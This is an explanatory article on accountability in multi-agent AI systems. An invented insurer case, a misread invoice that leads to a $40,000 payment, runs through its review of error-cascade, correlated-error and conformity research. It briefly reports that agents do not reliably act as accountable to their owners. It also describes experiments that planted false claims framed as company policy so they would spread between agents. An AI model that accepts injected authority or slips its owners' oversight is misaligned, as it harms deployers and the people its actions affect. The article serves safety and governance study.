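# Accountability and Error in Multi-Agent AI Systems: Narrow Scope, Logs and Human Control of High-Stakes Actions

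## Multi-agent systems and what accountability requires

A multi-agent system is a set of two or more AI agents whose outputs or actions affect one another. In the industry, "AI agent" now usually means a language model with software that lets it take actions such as querying a database, editing a file, sending an email or paying an invoice. Companies divide work among agents for much the same reasons that they divide it among employees. In both cases, when the result is wrong, someone has to find the cause and someone has to answer for it. The employee who made the mistake is often also the person who answers for it. An agent can make a mistake but can't answer for it in any way that would satisfy a customer who lost money, so someone other than the agent has to be accountable.

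The study of multi-agent systems is decades older than language models. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) draws on that research to argue that considering only what a single agent can do leaves gaps in safety and accountability, because many risks come from agents acting together or at cross-purposes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a guide for organisations from Australia's Gradient Institute, similarly states that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents."

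### The agent loop

An agent differs from other uses of a language model in that it runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on the task, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome, and repeats. A separate piece of software, the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as new input. Further software, the scaffold, supplies tools and often a memory. The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it, even if the model doesn't ask for permission.

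A fixed sequence of model calls with no loop is a workflow, not an agent by this definition, though workflows can also pass errors along.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* sorts an agent's tools into three kinds. Data tools fetch information, action tools change something, such as a customer record, and orchestration tools are other agents that it can call. An agent with only data tools can be wrong, but one with action tools can also act on its mistakes, for example by moving money. If an agent has orchestration tools, its mistakes can also cause a second agent with bank access to move money.

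### How agents connect

The simplest connection between agents is the handoff, in which one agent passes work, information or instructions to another. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a guide for programmers, uses the term more strictly, to mean moving control of the conversation to a specialist agent. The guide's alternative is for a manager agent to call the specialist as a tool and keep "ownership" of the reply. That word is a little misleading, because it refers to which agent writes the final answer, not which person at the company is accountable for it.

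A handoff between agents can use free text or fixed fields. Reid and colleagues give the example of a claims agent that passes on a claim number, a policy number, an incident date, an amount and a list of documents instead of a paragraph of prose. With fixed fields, the receiving software can detect a missing entry and stop. It can't detect a wrong entry as easily, because a field for a dollar amount accepts 40,000 as readily as 4,000.

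Agents also affect one another without sending messages, as when one saves a file in a shared folder and another reads it the next day. Many systems also have a memory that carries condensed notes from one session to the next, because a model can take in only so much text at once. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* notes that condensing can lose information. Shared files and memory make failures harder to trace, because a mistaken payment on Friday may result from a note that a different agent saved on Monday.

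Most designs are variations on a few arrangements. In a chain, each agent finishes its stage and passes the result to the next. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, studied a chain made up of a planner, an executor that carries out the plan, and a critic that checks the result. In a second common design, an orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts to worker agents and combines their results. Peer agents have no controller and reach a result through debate or negotiation.

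The choice of architecture affects how hard a later investigation will be. According to *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), a comparison of agent architectures, chains are often easier to evaluate because the boundaries between stages stay clear, an orchestrator concentrates responsibility in one place, and systems of peer agents are harder to audit. An orchestrator gives investigators an obvious place to start, but the fault may lie elsewhere. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026), a survey of agent software, also describes the orchestrator as a single point of failure. Workers generally don't see the whole task, so they are badly placed to notice when the orchestrator has divided it wrongly.

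Deliberately connected agents were still uncommon in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms, including online marketplaces, insurers and financial companies, and found that organisations had many agents but rarely designed them to coordinate. The main exception was coding tools, which start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Some customer-facing systems passed a query from a router to a specialist, often with only one agent active at a time. The consultation reflected one point in time in a fast-changing market. Productivity agents that nobody meant to connect could already interact through shared documents and calendars.

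### An invented example: the $40,000 payment

Suppose an insurer handles household claims with four agents in a chain. A customer's dishwasher leaks, and she claims $4,000 for the kitchen floor, with the repairer's invoice attached. The intake agent reads the invoice and enters the amount in the claim record as $40,000. The policy-lookup agent finds that her policy covers water damage up to $60,000 and adds this to the record. The assessment agent compares the amount with the limit and marks the claim for payment, and the payment agent pays $40,000.

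An outside vendor supplies the language model that all four agents run on. The insurer wrote the agents' instructions and set their permissions, which makes it the deployer. A claims manager supervises the agents and can open any claim or stop any agent, but no step requires her approval, and the money has been paid out before she looks at the file.

Real insurers run systems roughly like this, with important differences. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims for food that spoils in power cuts, mostly under 500 Australian dollars. Allianz says the system uses seven agents. One plans the work, five deal with data security, coverage, the weather, fraud and the amount, and an audit agent summarises all their decisions for a member of staff, who decides on the payment. By contrast,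 Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that its German pet insurance business processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025, with uncertain cases going to human experts.

### Four questions in one

"Who is responsible for the lost $36,000?" can mean at least four things.

One question of accountability can be which agent caused the insurer's mistaken payment. The intake agent entered the wrong figure, the assessment agent could have compared it with the invoice but didn't, and the payment agent sent the money. Intake is the cause if that means the earliest error, but payment is the cause if it means the last point at which a check would have prevented the loss. Reid and colleagues call this causal attribution and warn that some failures have no decisive step, because the harm resulted from many actions that were each reasonable. The insurer still needs an answer, or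 at least a list of candidates, to know what to repair.

It can also mean "who authorised the payment?" Reid and colleagues call this principal attribution, after the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Somebody at the insurer gave the payment agent permission to pay claims of this size. An investigator may know which agent was at fault and still be unable to find that person, for instance because the agent logs in through an account that several departments share. Reid and colleagues treat this as a gap that organisations can close with existing identity technology, which makes it easier to solve than causation.

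Moral responsibility is separate and depends on what people knew, what they could have foreseen and what they were free to do about it. If the claims manager had asked for a cap on payments and her director had refused, most people would blame the director. If nobody had any reason to expect the error, perhaps no one deserves blame.

Legal liability concerns who must compensate whoever was harmed or bear a penalty, and it does not always require moral fault. Under strict liability, a party answers for certain harms even if it took every reasonable care. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, cite this as a case in which someone is accountable without being morally responsible. Company law can also hold a firm liable instead of its individual employees. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes this as a precedent for harms that no single agent fully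 caused. The precedent fits the invented insurer quite well because one firm deploys all four agents, but it fits less well when the agents belong to different firms.

The four answers can all differ. The intake agent caused the payment, the head of operations authorised it, nobody behaved badly, and the insurer bears the loss. Answering one question also does not answer the next. Proof that the intake agent misread an invoice does not settle whether the insurer can recover anything from the vendor. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) argues that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility is spread across owners, users and system designers, and that in the worst case there is a responsibility gap, where no person seems to be the right one to hold accountable.

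### A named party, a record, and power to correct

Accountability is narrower than responsibility. The standard definition comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, in which Bovens (2007) examined whether European Union institutions were accountable to anyone. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

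Two features of Bovens's definition matter for agents. First, he holds that transparency is not enough, because publishing information does not oblige any particular body to examine it. An insurer that stores every message its agents exchange but assigns nobody to read them is transparent in a sense, but not accountable. Second, consequences must be possible, even if the forum never imposes them. Bovens acknowledges that this is disputed and that some would require only reporting and debate. He sides with those who include sanctions because he thinks the possibility of sanctions distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information.

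Novelli and colleagues carry this over to AI and add that accountability usually answers to an earlier act of delegation. Someone hands over a task, and power with it, and in exchange can examine how the other party used that power. (They call the answering party an "agent", in the older sense of anyone who acts for another, and they mean a person or an organisation.)

Accountability in a system like the insurer's has three practical requirements. The first is an actor who can answer for what happens. The payment agent can't fill that role, because it can produce an apology on request but loses nothing if the apology is inadequate. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it. The claims manager is the obvious candidate, but she is a fair choice only if she has some say over those guardrails,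 such as the power to change the payment limit.

The forum then needs a record to establish the facts. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, for whom accountability involves establishing facts and assigning causality as well as judging and sanctioning. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) studied agents making risky decisions in pairs and found that what the agents stated about responsibility had little connection to how they had compromised with their partners. Paired choices about risk differ considerably from insurance claims, so the result may not transfer neatly, but it makes an agent's own explanation a poor substitute for a record of what the agent did.

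Finally, accountability requires the power to correct errors. Reid and colleagues say reviewers should be able to stop an agent, pause the workflow, revoke the agent's access to tools and undo pending actions. Without these powers, people can approve but cannot meaningfully intervene. Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns conduct that has already happened, and by then it may be too late to recover $36,000 from a stranger's bank account. But he includes a forum's power to block or amend a decision among the possible consequences, and for payments that power may be the most useful.

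### What carries over from human organisations

Insurers have long had most of these controls for human staff. A clerk who approves a claim doesn't also issue the payment. Employees can access only the systems their jobs require, auditors can trace a payment through the files, and the company investigates suppliers before relying on them. Reid and colleagues think organisations can extend these practices to agents. In the invented case, duties are already nominally separated, since one agent assesses claims and another pays them.

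But these practices rest on assumptions about people, some of which don't hold for AI agents. A clerk who misreads decimal points works slowly enough that a supervisor who samples the files has a fair chance of noticing. Agents can repeat the same error across a whole queue of claims before anyone opens the first one. Errors can also cascade, with each agent building on the previous one's mistake, faster than a person can intervene.

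Copying is arguably the stranger difference. Ten clerks have ten sets of habits, whereas ten running instances of one agent have the same flaw ten times over. The insurer's four agents have different instructions but run on one vendor's model, so an invoice layout that misleads the intake agent may well mislead the assessment agent too. Separation of duties works among people partly because the second person brings a second mind. (Copying has an upside: correcting one specification corrects every instance that the insurer starts from it, which no staff training course can manage.)

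Agents' identities are also short-lived. An instance may exist for a single claim and then end, and unless the insurer has stored its inputs and actions, no one can investigate what it did. Sanctions don't deter agents either. Dismissal and lawsuits deter people because people can anticipate them. The insurer can rewrite an agent's instructions or switch it off, which may well fix the fault, but the prospect of this doesn't give the agent a reason to be careful beforehand. *Agents of Chaos* reports that agents do not reliably behave as if they were accountable to their owners, even where the people around them assume that the owner is responsible. The incentive to take care has to reach the people who build, deploy and supervise the agents, because only they can respond to it.

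Three measures are meant to keep such people in control. Detailed logs record, in time order, what each agent received, sent and did, so that an investigator could find the step at which $4,000 became $40,000. Narrow permissions limit each agent's action scope, which is the set of actions it can technically take and the data it can technically use. With these limits, the payment agent could not send more than a fixed sum, whatever the claim record contained. The third measure is a ban on agents taking high-stakes actions alone. It requires an approval gate, a point where the action waits for an authorised person, before any action whose harm would be large, hard to reverse, or borne by people who did not choose the risk.

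## How an error passes from one agent to the next

In an error cascade, agents accept an earlier agent's mistake as valid input and build on it. The invented insurer's $40,000 payment is an example, and it is awkward to investigate because three of the four agents roughly followed their instructions.

### One wrong figure, four agents

Suppose the intake agent enters $40,000 instead of $4,000 and then writes a note for the next agent: "Dishwasher leak, kitchen floor damaged, repair invoice for $40,000 attached, documents complete." The note's fluency is part of the problem. The wrong figure appears among four true statements in the same confident prose, with nothing to show which details the agent copied from the invoice and which it summarised or guessed.

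*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how false claims spread among agents. It distinguishes errors of fact, which contradict the outside world, from errors of faithfulness, which contradict or go beyond the agent's source material. The intake agent's mistake is at least an error of faithfulness, so the insurer's own files already contain the evidence that would expose it.

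The policy-lookup agent is responsible only for the policy, so it doesn't open the invoice. It notes that the claim falls within the policy limit, which is true of $40,000 and would also be true of $4,000, but in the file its comment looks like a second agent's confirmation of the amount. The assessment agent checks the amount only against that limit. Xie and colleagues define an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output depends on the claim, even if the agent never repeats it. By that definition, the payment agent adopts the error when it makes the transfer.

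No agent compares the payment with the original task, a customer's request for $4,000. A line of code could do this, but no agent's instructions call for it, and by the payment stage the customer's request may not be in the agent's input.

### What a structured handoff can stop

Fixed fields alone expose missing entries but not wrong amounts. A wrong amount is easier to catch when the handoff includes evidence for it. The insurer could require the intake agent to pass on the amount, where on the invoice it found that amount, and whether anything has confirmed it. The sum the customer asked for could come directly from the claim form, with no agent retyping it. Ordinary software could then compare the two sums and stop the claim when they differ by $36,000.

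This works for errors that make two fields inconsistent. It doesn't help if the customer typed $40,000 herself, and it helps little with errors of judgement, such as describing a slow leak as a sudden one. Fixed fields also lose any information the designer didn't foresee. If the repairer wrote "estimate only" on the invoice and the form has no place for remarks, a free-text handoff would have been better.

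Xie and colleagues came closest to testing this idea, with a program placed between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares each one with a store of confirmed claims. The program passes on claims that follow from the store. It blocks claims that contradict the store and returns them to the sender for rewriting, along with the conflicting evidence. If it can neither confirm nor refute a claim, it either passes the claim on with a warning or sends it to a fuller check, depending on the setting.

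The researchers then planted false claims in three agent frameworks (software kits for building such systems), often presenting the claims as company policy or urgent security advice. On average across these tests, the final result was free of the false claim in 89% of runs under the lightest setting and 94% under the strictest. When the agents only reviewed their own messages before sending them, the figure was 32%.

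A further test removed one part of the program at a time. With detection but no blocking, 3.1% of runs ended clean, compared with 2.2% with no protection. Warnings that nobody had to act on made almost no difference. An insurer that adds an "unverified" flag to its claim records would probably see the same result unless the flag stops the payment.

Stricter blocking used more tokens (the chunks of text in which models read and write), about 57,600 for each usable result at the strictest setting against 21,200 at the lightest. Two rival safeguards kept the false claim out of the final result in more than three-quarters of runs, but they produced a clean, usable result in only 11% and 16% of runs. Much of their apparent safety therefore came from stopping the work. The checks also relied partly on a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves. An insurer has a comparable reference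 for policy limits, but for a new invoice it has only the invoice itself.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose that four agents work in a chain, each errs on 5% of claims, the errors are independent, and any error ruins the result. A claim comes out right only if all four agents get it right, which has a probability of 0.95⁴, or about 0.815. The chain therefore fails on about 18.5% of claims, compared with 5% for each agent. For n agents with an error rate of p, the failure rate is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a chain of ten agents with a 5% error rate would fail on about 40% of claims.

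If a checker after each agent catches and repairs 70% of errors and never spoils correct work, each agent's effective error rate falls from 5% to 1.5%, and the chain fails on 1 − 0.985⁴ of claims, or about 5.9%. By the same arithmetic, a single checker at the end that caught and repaired 70% of the mishandled claims would do about as well (18.5% × 0.3 is 5.6%). But it would have to find a mistake that three other agents had already built on, and it would have to act before the payment was made.

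Independence is the weakest of these assumptions, and dropping it has an odd effect. If all four agents stumble on the same 5% of claims, say those with smudged invoices, the chain fails on 5% of claims and not 18.5%. Shared mistakes make the chain look better. What suffers is the checker, because one that runs on the same model may miss exactly the mistakes that the other agents make, and its 70% might then be closer to zero. (Shared mistakes also undermine voting among agents.)

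The formula also leaves out repair. If each later agent fixed 35% of the errors it received while still making its own at a rate of 5%, the four-agent chain would fail on about 10.9% of claims. Bad input can also raise the failure rate. An agent that errs on 5% of claims with clean input may err far more often when the file lists a kitchen floor at $40,000, because it may read the photographs as showing structural damage. So 18.5% is a baseline, and experiments are needed to show whether real systems fail more or less often.

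### Whether errors spread or die out

The experiments at first seem to disagree. Xie and colleagues planted an outdated but plausible notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents came to rely on it. They tested six common frameworks, two each for chains, stars with a central agent, and meshes in which agents broadcast to one another. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even where the system included a reviewer or a quality-assurance role. In the meshes, this took at most three message steps.

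They model the spread with an equation much like those epidemiologists use. Let s be the probability that an agent holds the false claim. One round later, the probability is (1 − δ)s + (1 − s)f, where δ is the chance that the agent drops the claim and f is the chance that it picks the claim up from agents upstream. If k upstream agents hold the claim and each passes it on with probability β, then f = 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ. This is the earlier compounding formula, with exposures in place of agents. For the mesh, the fitted β was 0.37, so an agent without the claim would have a 37% chance of picking it up in a round if one upstream agent held it, and a 75% chance if three did. The fitted δ never exceeded 0.025 in any arrangement, so agents rarely dropped the claim once they held it.

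The equation also implies that an error should grow in the early rounds if βρ(A) is greater than δ. Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the network of connections, which is larger when agents feed many messages back to one another. Xie and colleagues offer this condition as a heuristic warning sign, not a calibrated forecast. In a strictly one-way chain like the insurer's, ρ(A) is zero, so the condition gives no warning even though an error can still travel the whole length of the chain to the payment.

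The 100% result probably doesn't carry over very far to ordinary mistakes. The notice was in the system-level instructions that a developer gives an agent, and developers want agents to rely on those instructions. In the same study, a bare false claim inserted into an ordinary message mostly failed to reach the final result. Its success rate was near zero in almost every setting and peaked at 46.7%, for one framework on multi-step logic and calculation problems. The same kind of claim, presented as company policy, got through in 85% to 100% of runs in five of the frameworks. Agents seem to give a great deal of weight to apparent authority, which is worrying for the insurer because a figure in an official claim record looks more authoritative than a remark in a chat.

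How far a false claim spread also depended on where it started. In the two star-shaped frameworks, a false claim that started with the central agent, the orchestrator, reached every agent. If it started with a worker, it reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other, because a worker's mistake spreads only if the orchestrator repeats it.

Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections are harder. They cite a correction at the second step, which came after 1.0 rounds of contaminated messages, and one at the sixth step, which came after 3.9. These figures mostly show that errors accumulate while nobody corrects them, which is almost certain to happen. They don't measure how hard the later correction was.

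Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found the opposite pattern. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. They split every answer into single claims and scored these using reference facts and a model acting as judge. The resulting hallucination score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more unsupported content. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last.

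Some of that fall comes from the choice of models. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first in these runs and that LLaMA always went last in the three-agent chains, so the comparison is partly between two models. In a separate test that varied the order, the final score with GPT-5.3 last was 0.326 or 0.338, depending on the order of the other two. Compared with GPT-5.3's score in first place, these results suggest that somewhat more than half of the fall came from repair rather than the change of model.

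What happened to individual claims is more informative than the average:

| Fate of a claim between one agent and the next | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Still false | 21.3% |
| Weakened, closer to the facts | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Made worse | 7.3% |
| Correct, then distorted or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
| Changed in some other way | 1.6% |

The agents repaired errors far more often than they amplified them. But an agent can also lower a hallucination score by saying less, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the same three agents. Losing a detail matters little in an encyclopaedia answer, but in a claim file it could be the exclusion that makes the claim invalid.

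A difference in design may explain much of the conflict between these results. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, every agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, and was asked to refine them. In the invented insurer case, the assessment agent has neither the invoice nor an instruction to doubt the figure. The explanation fits that case well, but it is a guess, because neither study varied this factor on its own.

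In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to predict how much an error will change a system's final answer, using measurements of single agents. They run the same question twice, once with a planted error and once without, and a separate model scores how far the two versions differ at each agent's input and output. From these pairs they fit two sets of weights for each agent, one for how upstream differences combine in its input and one for how the agent passes them on. They then multiply the weights along the connections to predict how much the final answer will differ. In the simplest case, an agent that halves the difference it receives has a weight of 0.5, and three such agents in a row would pass on an eighth of the original difference.

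Yu and colleagues tested the method on three Qwen models, six arrangements of agents and 1,500 questions. The predicted ranking of conditions by susceptibility had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.47 for a regression that left out the individual agents. When they gave retrieved documents to the agent the method identified as weakest, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points, with 16% more tokens used. The baseline had no retrieval, so the gain reflects both the added evidence and the choice of where to put it. The predictions also estimate how much a planted error changes an answer, not how likely the answer is to be wrong. An insurer could still run such paired tests before launch, at little expense, to learn whether its assessment agent passes on every figure it receives.

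### How much adding agents changes the failure rate

Studies that plant errors don't measure how often systems fail in ordinary work. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) was an early attempt to find out. According to a summary by Xie and colleagues, Cemri and colleagues analysed more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs and sorted the failures into 14 modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the result. Weak delegation and ambiguous instructions were recurring causes. The categories are still in use, and they are probably more useful now than any count of failures in the systems of that time. However, a list of this kind can't show whether a single agent would have failed on the same tasks.

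Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, covered web research, financial analysis, crafting objects in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line jobs. Each model worked alone and in four multi-agent arrangements, with the same tools, prompts and computing budget, making 260 configurations in all. In the independent arrangement, agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. The centralised arrangement had an orchestrator, the decentralised one had agents debating as peers, and the hybrid had an orchestrator and some discussion among peers.

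The study's most quoted result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because a single agent already failed on 53.4% of tasks.

Kim and colleagues report two measures. The task-level ratio is the multi-agent system's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level factor, the source of the 17.2 and 4.4 figures, is meant to measure how much extra work coordination failures cause. They estimate it by analysing the tokens in the records of each run, but the main text gives no formula for it. The table shows both measures, but its task-level ratios are calculated from the study's average failure rates and are slightly lower than the range Kim and colleagues report.

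| Arrangement | Success rate | Task-level error ratio | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

On the measure a customer would notice, independent agents failed about a fifth more often than one agent, and the other arrangements made almost no difference on average. The 17.2 figure isn't evidence of a cascade, because the independent agents never sent one another messages and so couldn't have built on one another's mistakes. Their errors went into the final answer because nothing compared their answers. In the paper's statistical analysis, the trace-level factor did not significantly predict success by itself (p = 0.658), but it did in combination with how well a single agent performed.

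The averages combine very different results. With an orchestrator, success in financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. In the Minecraft tasks, independent agents brought success down from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%. The researchers explain that financial questions split naturally, so one agent can read company filings while another reads the news, whereas crafting a wall takes three steps in a fixed order. An orchestrator that assigns one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory only adds messages, which leave less of a fixed budget for reasoning. An insurance claim seems to fall in between, since coverage and fraud checks can run side by side but the payment has to wait for both.

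Kim and colleagues also measured how often each kind of error occurred, building on Cemri and colleagues' scheme. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, appeared at a rate of 1.8% under an orchestrator, 3.2% among peers and 12.4% in the hybrid. Numerical errors were more common in every design. Their rate was 20.9% to 24.1% for single agents, and an orchestrator reduced it only to 18.3%. The orchestrator had a larger effect on the loss of earlier context, which fell from 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents to 8.3%. If that pattern holds for claims work, an orchestrator would be better at noticing a missing policy number than a misplaced zero in an amount.

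The study also offers a formula for choosing an arrangement. On data held back from the fitting, it explains only about 37% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373). A version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add very little. The formula is better at ranking arrangements, and it correctly predicted the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. In a further test on three newer models, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best for each.

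### Whether better models make the problem disappear

Better models make fewer mistakes, which lowers the failure rate of the whole chain. If each of the four agents erred on 1% of claims instead of 5%, the chain would fail on 3.9%. Kim and colleagues found that success rose steadily with a model's general ability in every arrangement, but that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. A better model may therefore let the insurer replace the four agents with one, which would remove the handoffs where information can be lost.

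Companies will probably use more than four agents. A chain of twenty agents that each err 1% of the time fails 18.2% of the time, almost the same rate as the four less reliable agents. Whether reliability improves faster than chains lengthen depends on what companies choose to build, and can't be determined from a benchmark.

The evidence on stronger models is mixed and too thin to show a trend. Kim and colleagues tested only three, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, all since superseded, and only on the web research tasks. The best multi-agent arrangement succeeded on 48% to 50% of tasks. Independent GPT-5.2 agents failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, the same ratio as the average for the older models. For the two Gemini models the ratio was slightly below 1, so leaving agents unchecked no longer raised the failure rate.

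A newer model isn't always more careful, either. GPT-5.3 was the newest model in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, but chains that ended with it had more unsupported claims than chains that ended with the much older LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. The chains ending with GPT-5.3 were also slightly more accurate (0.79 against 0.77), because GPT-5.3 kept more of the content, both good and bad.

Some of the insurer's problem comes from the deployer's decisions, which a better model wouldn't change. An assessment agent that never receives the invoice can't see that intake misread it. A very good one might find $40,000 odd for a kitchen floor and ask to see the invoice, but only if the deployer has given it instructions that allow questions and permission to open the file.

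## Why several agents can agree on the same mistake

An insurer worried about misread invoices could have several agents check each amount and accept the majority's answer. This works less well with agents than with people, because agents are more likely to make the same mistake on the same file. Their errors may come from a shared source, such as the same model, training data, instructions or misleading document. Agents that see one another's answers may also conform to the apparent majority. Keeping them apart prevents this conformity but not errors from a shared source.

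### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose an insurer has three agents check each claim, and each agent is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, exactly two of them err on 2.7% of claims (3 × 0.1² × 0.9) and all three err on 0.1%, so the majority is wrong on 2.8% of claims. If the three always err together, the majority is wrong on 10% of claims, the same rate as a single agent, and the two extra agents add nothing.

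In most real systems, agents probably share some errors and make others independently. Suppose three agents are each wrong on 10% of claims. On half the claims, a shared cause makes them all right or all wrong, and on the other half they err independently. The majority is then wrong on 6.4% of claims, the average of 10% for the first half and 2.8% for the second. Using five agents would lower the figure only to 5.4%, and no number of agents could bring it below 5%, because extra votes correct only independent mistakes.

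An insurer can estimate how much its agents' errors overlap by taking claims for which a person has established the right amount and measuring how often the second agent errs when the first one does. That rate would be 10% if the errors were independent and 55% in the half-shared case. Measuring how often the agents agree isn't enough, since they also agree when they are all correct.

### How often models make the same mistake

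Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in over 350 models. In one dataset, from the Stanford leaderboard Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

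The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the probability that a second agent errs when the first one does. It can't go straight into the voting arithmetic, because the result of a vote also depends on how often both agents are wrong. If the agents vote only "correct" or "incorrect", the figure doesn't help at all, because two wrong agents always cast the same vote.

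Whether wrong agents give the same answer matters when many wrong answers are possible, as with an amount of money. Matching errors are harmful partly because they hide a disagreement that would have warned somebody. If the three agents with independent 10% error rates each report the amount they read, at least two of them err on 2.8% of claims. If two wrong agents match 60% of the time, the vote produces a wrong majority on about 1.7% of claims and no majority on the other 1.1%, which the insurer could send to a person. If they matched only a third of the time, wrong majorities would fall to about 1%.

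Some of the measured agreement may come from the tests rather than the models, since certain wrong options are more tempting than others and the answer key is sometimes wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models and found seven questions on which at least 36 chose the same "wrong" answer. The paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test.

Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. More surprisingly, so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. All these models are now old, but if the pattern has continued, an insurer that buys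 the best model from each of three vendors gets less variety than it might expect.

The same study used some models to grade other models' answers, which is close to what a checking agent does. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. A checking agent is therefore least likely to catch the errors it would have made itself.

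The shared cause of a mistake can also be outside the model. Reid and colleagues note that models are sensitive to small changes in prompt wording, so one badly worded instruction can mislead every agent that receives it. In the invented insurer's case, three agents from three vendors would all approve $40,000 if each received the claim record and none received the invoice. Having one agent open the invoice would be a cheaper and better check.

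### Moving towards the majority

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tested conformity in 23 open-weight models. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, the researchers asked again and added answers that supposedly came from other models. They had scripted these answers so they could vary the pressure without changing the question. They used MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice), GPQA (hard science, multiple choice) and SimpleQA (short factual answers with no options). The table shows how often a model gave up its correct answer for the scripted wrong one.

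| What the model saw | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority, one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers, bare answers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers, expressing certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong peers, each with a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Some of the "correct" answers were lucky guesses, which a model is likely to give up when challenged. Hussain and Nielbo therefore separately examined answers that a model had kept when one peer contradicted it. When four peers contradicted them, models still changed 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA, so guessing explains only part of the effect.

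Models conformed most when they had no way to check an answer. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, conformity fell as accuracy rose (a correlation of −0.92), while model size had no detectable effect. On SimpleQA, models gave up 77.5% of their correct answers when the answer was a number and 59.8% when it was a person's name. This is a concern for the insurer, whose agents mostly need to agree on numbers, though an agent that has the invoice can check the number against it.

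The tested models were fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters, and the table comes from runs in which they had to answer without reasoning first. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested also conformed, but mainly when the suggested answer was close to the model's own. Distant answers had a negligible effect. Ten peers did not reliably produce more conformity than five. Hussain and Nielbo found an increase between one peer and four, so perhaps the effect levels off after the first few peers.

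People also conform to a group's wrong answers, possibly more than models do. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models a wrong answer given by all seven scripted peers, and the models adopted it 13.3% of the time. They cite about 32% for people in Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which a group gave an obviously wrong answer. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but conformity alone doesn't seem to make a second agent a weaker check than a second person. The stronger reason to think it is weaker is that two agents may start with the same mistake.

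### Blind votes, dissenters and mixed models

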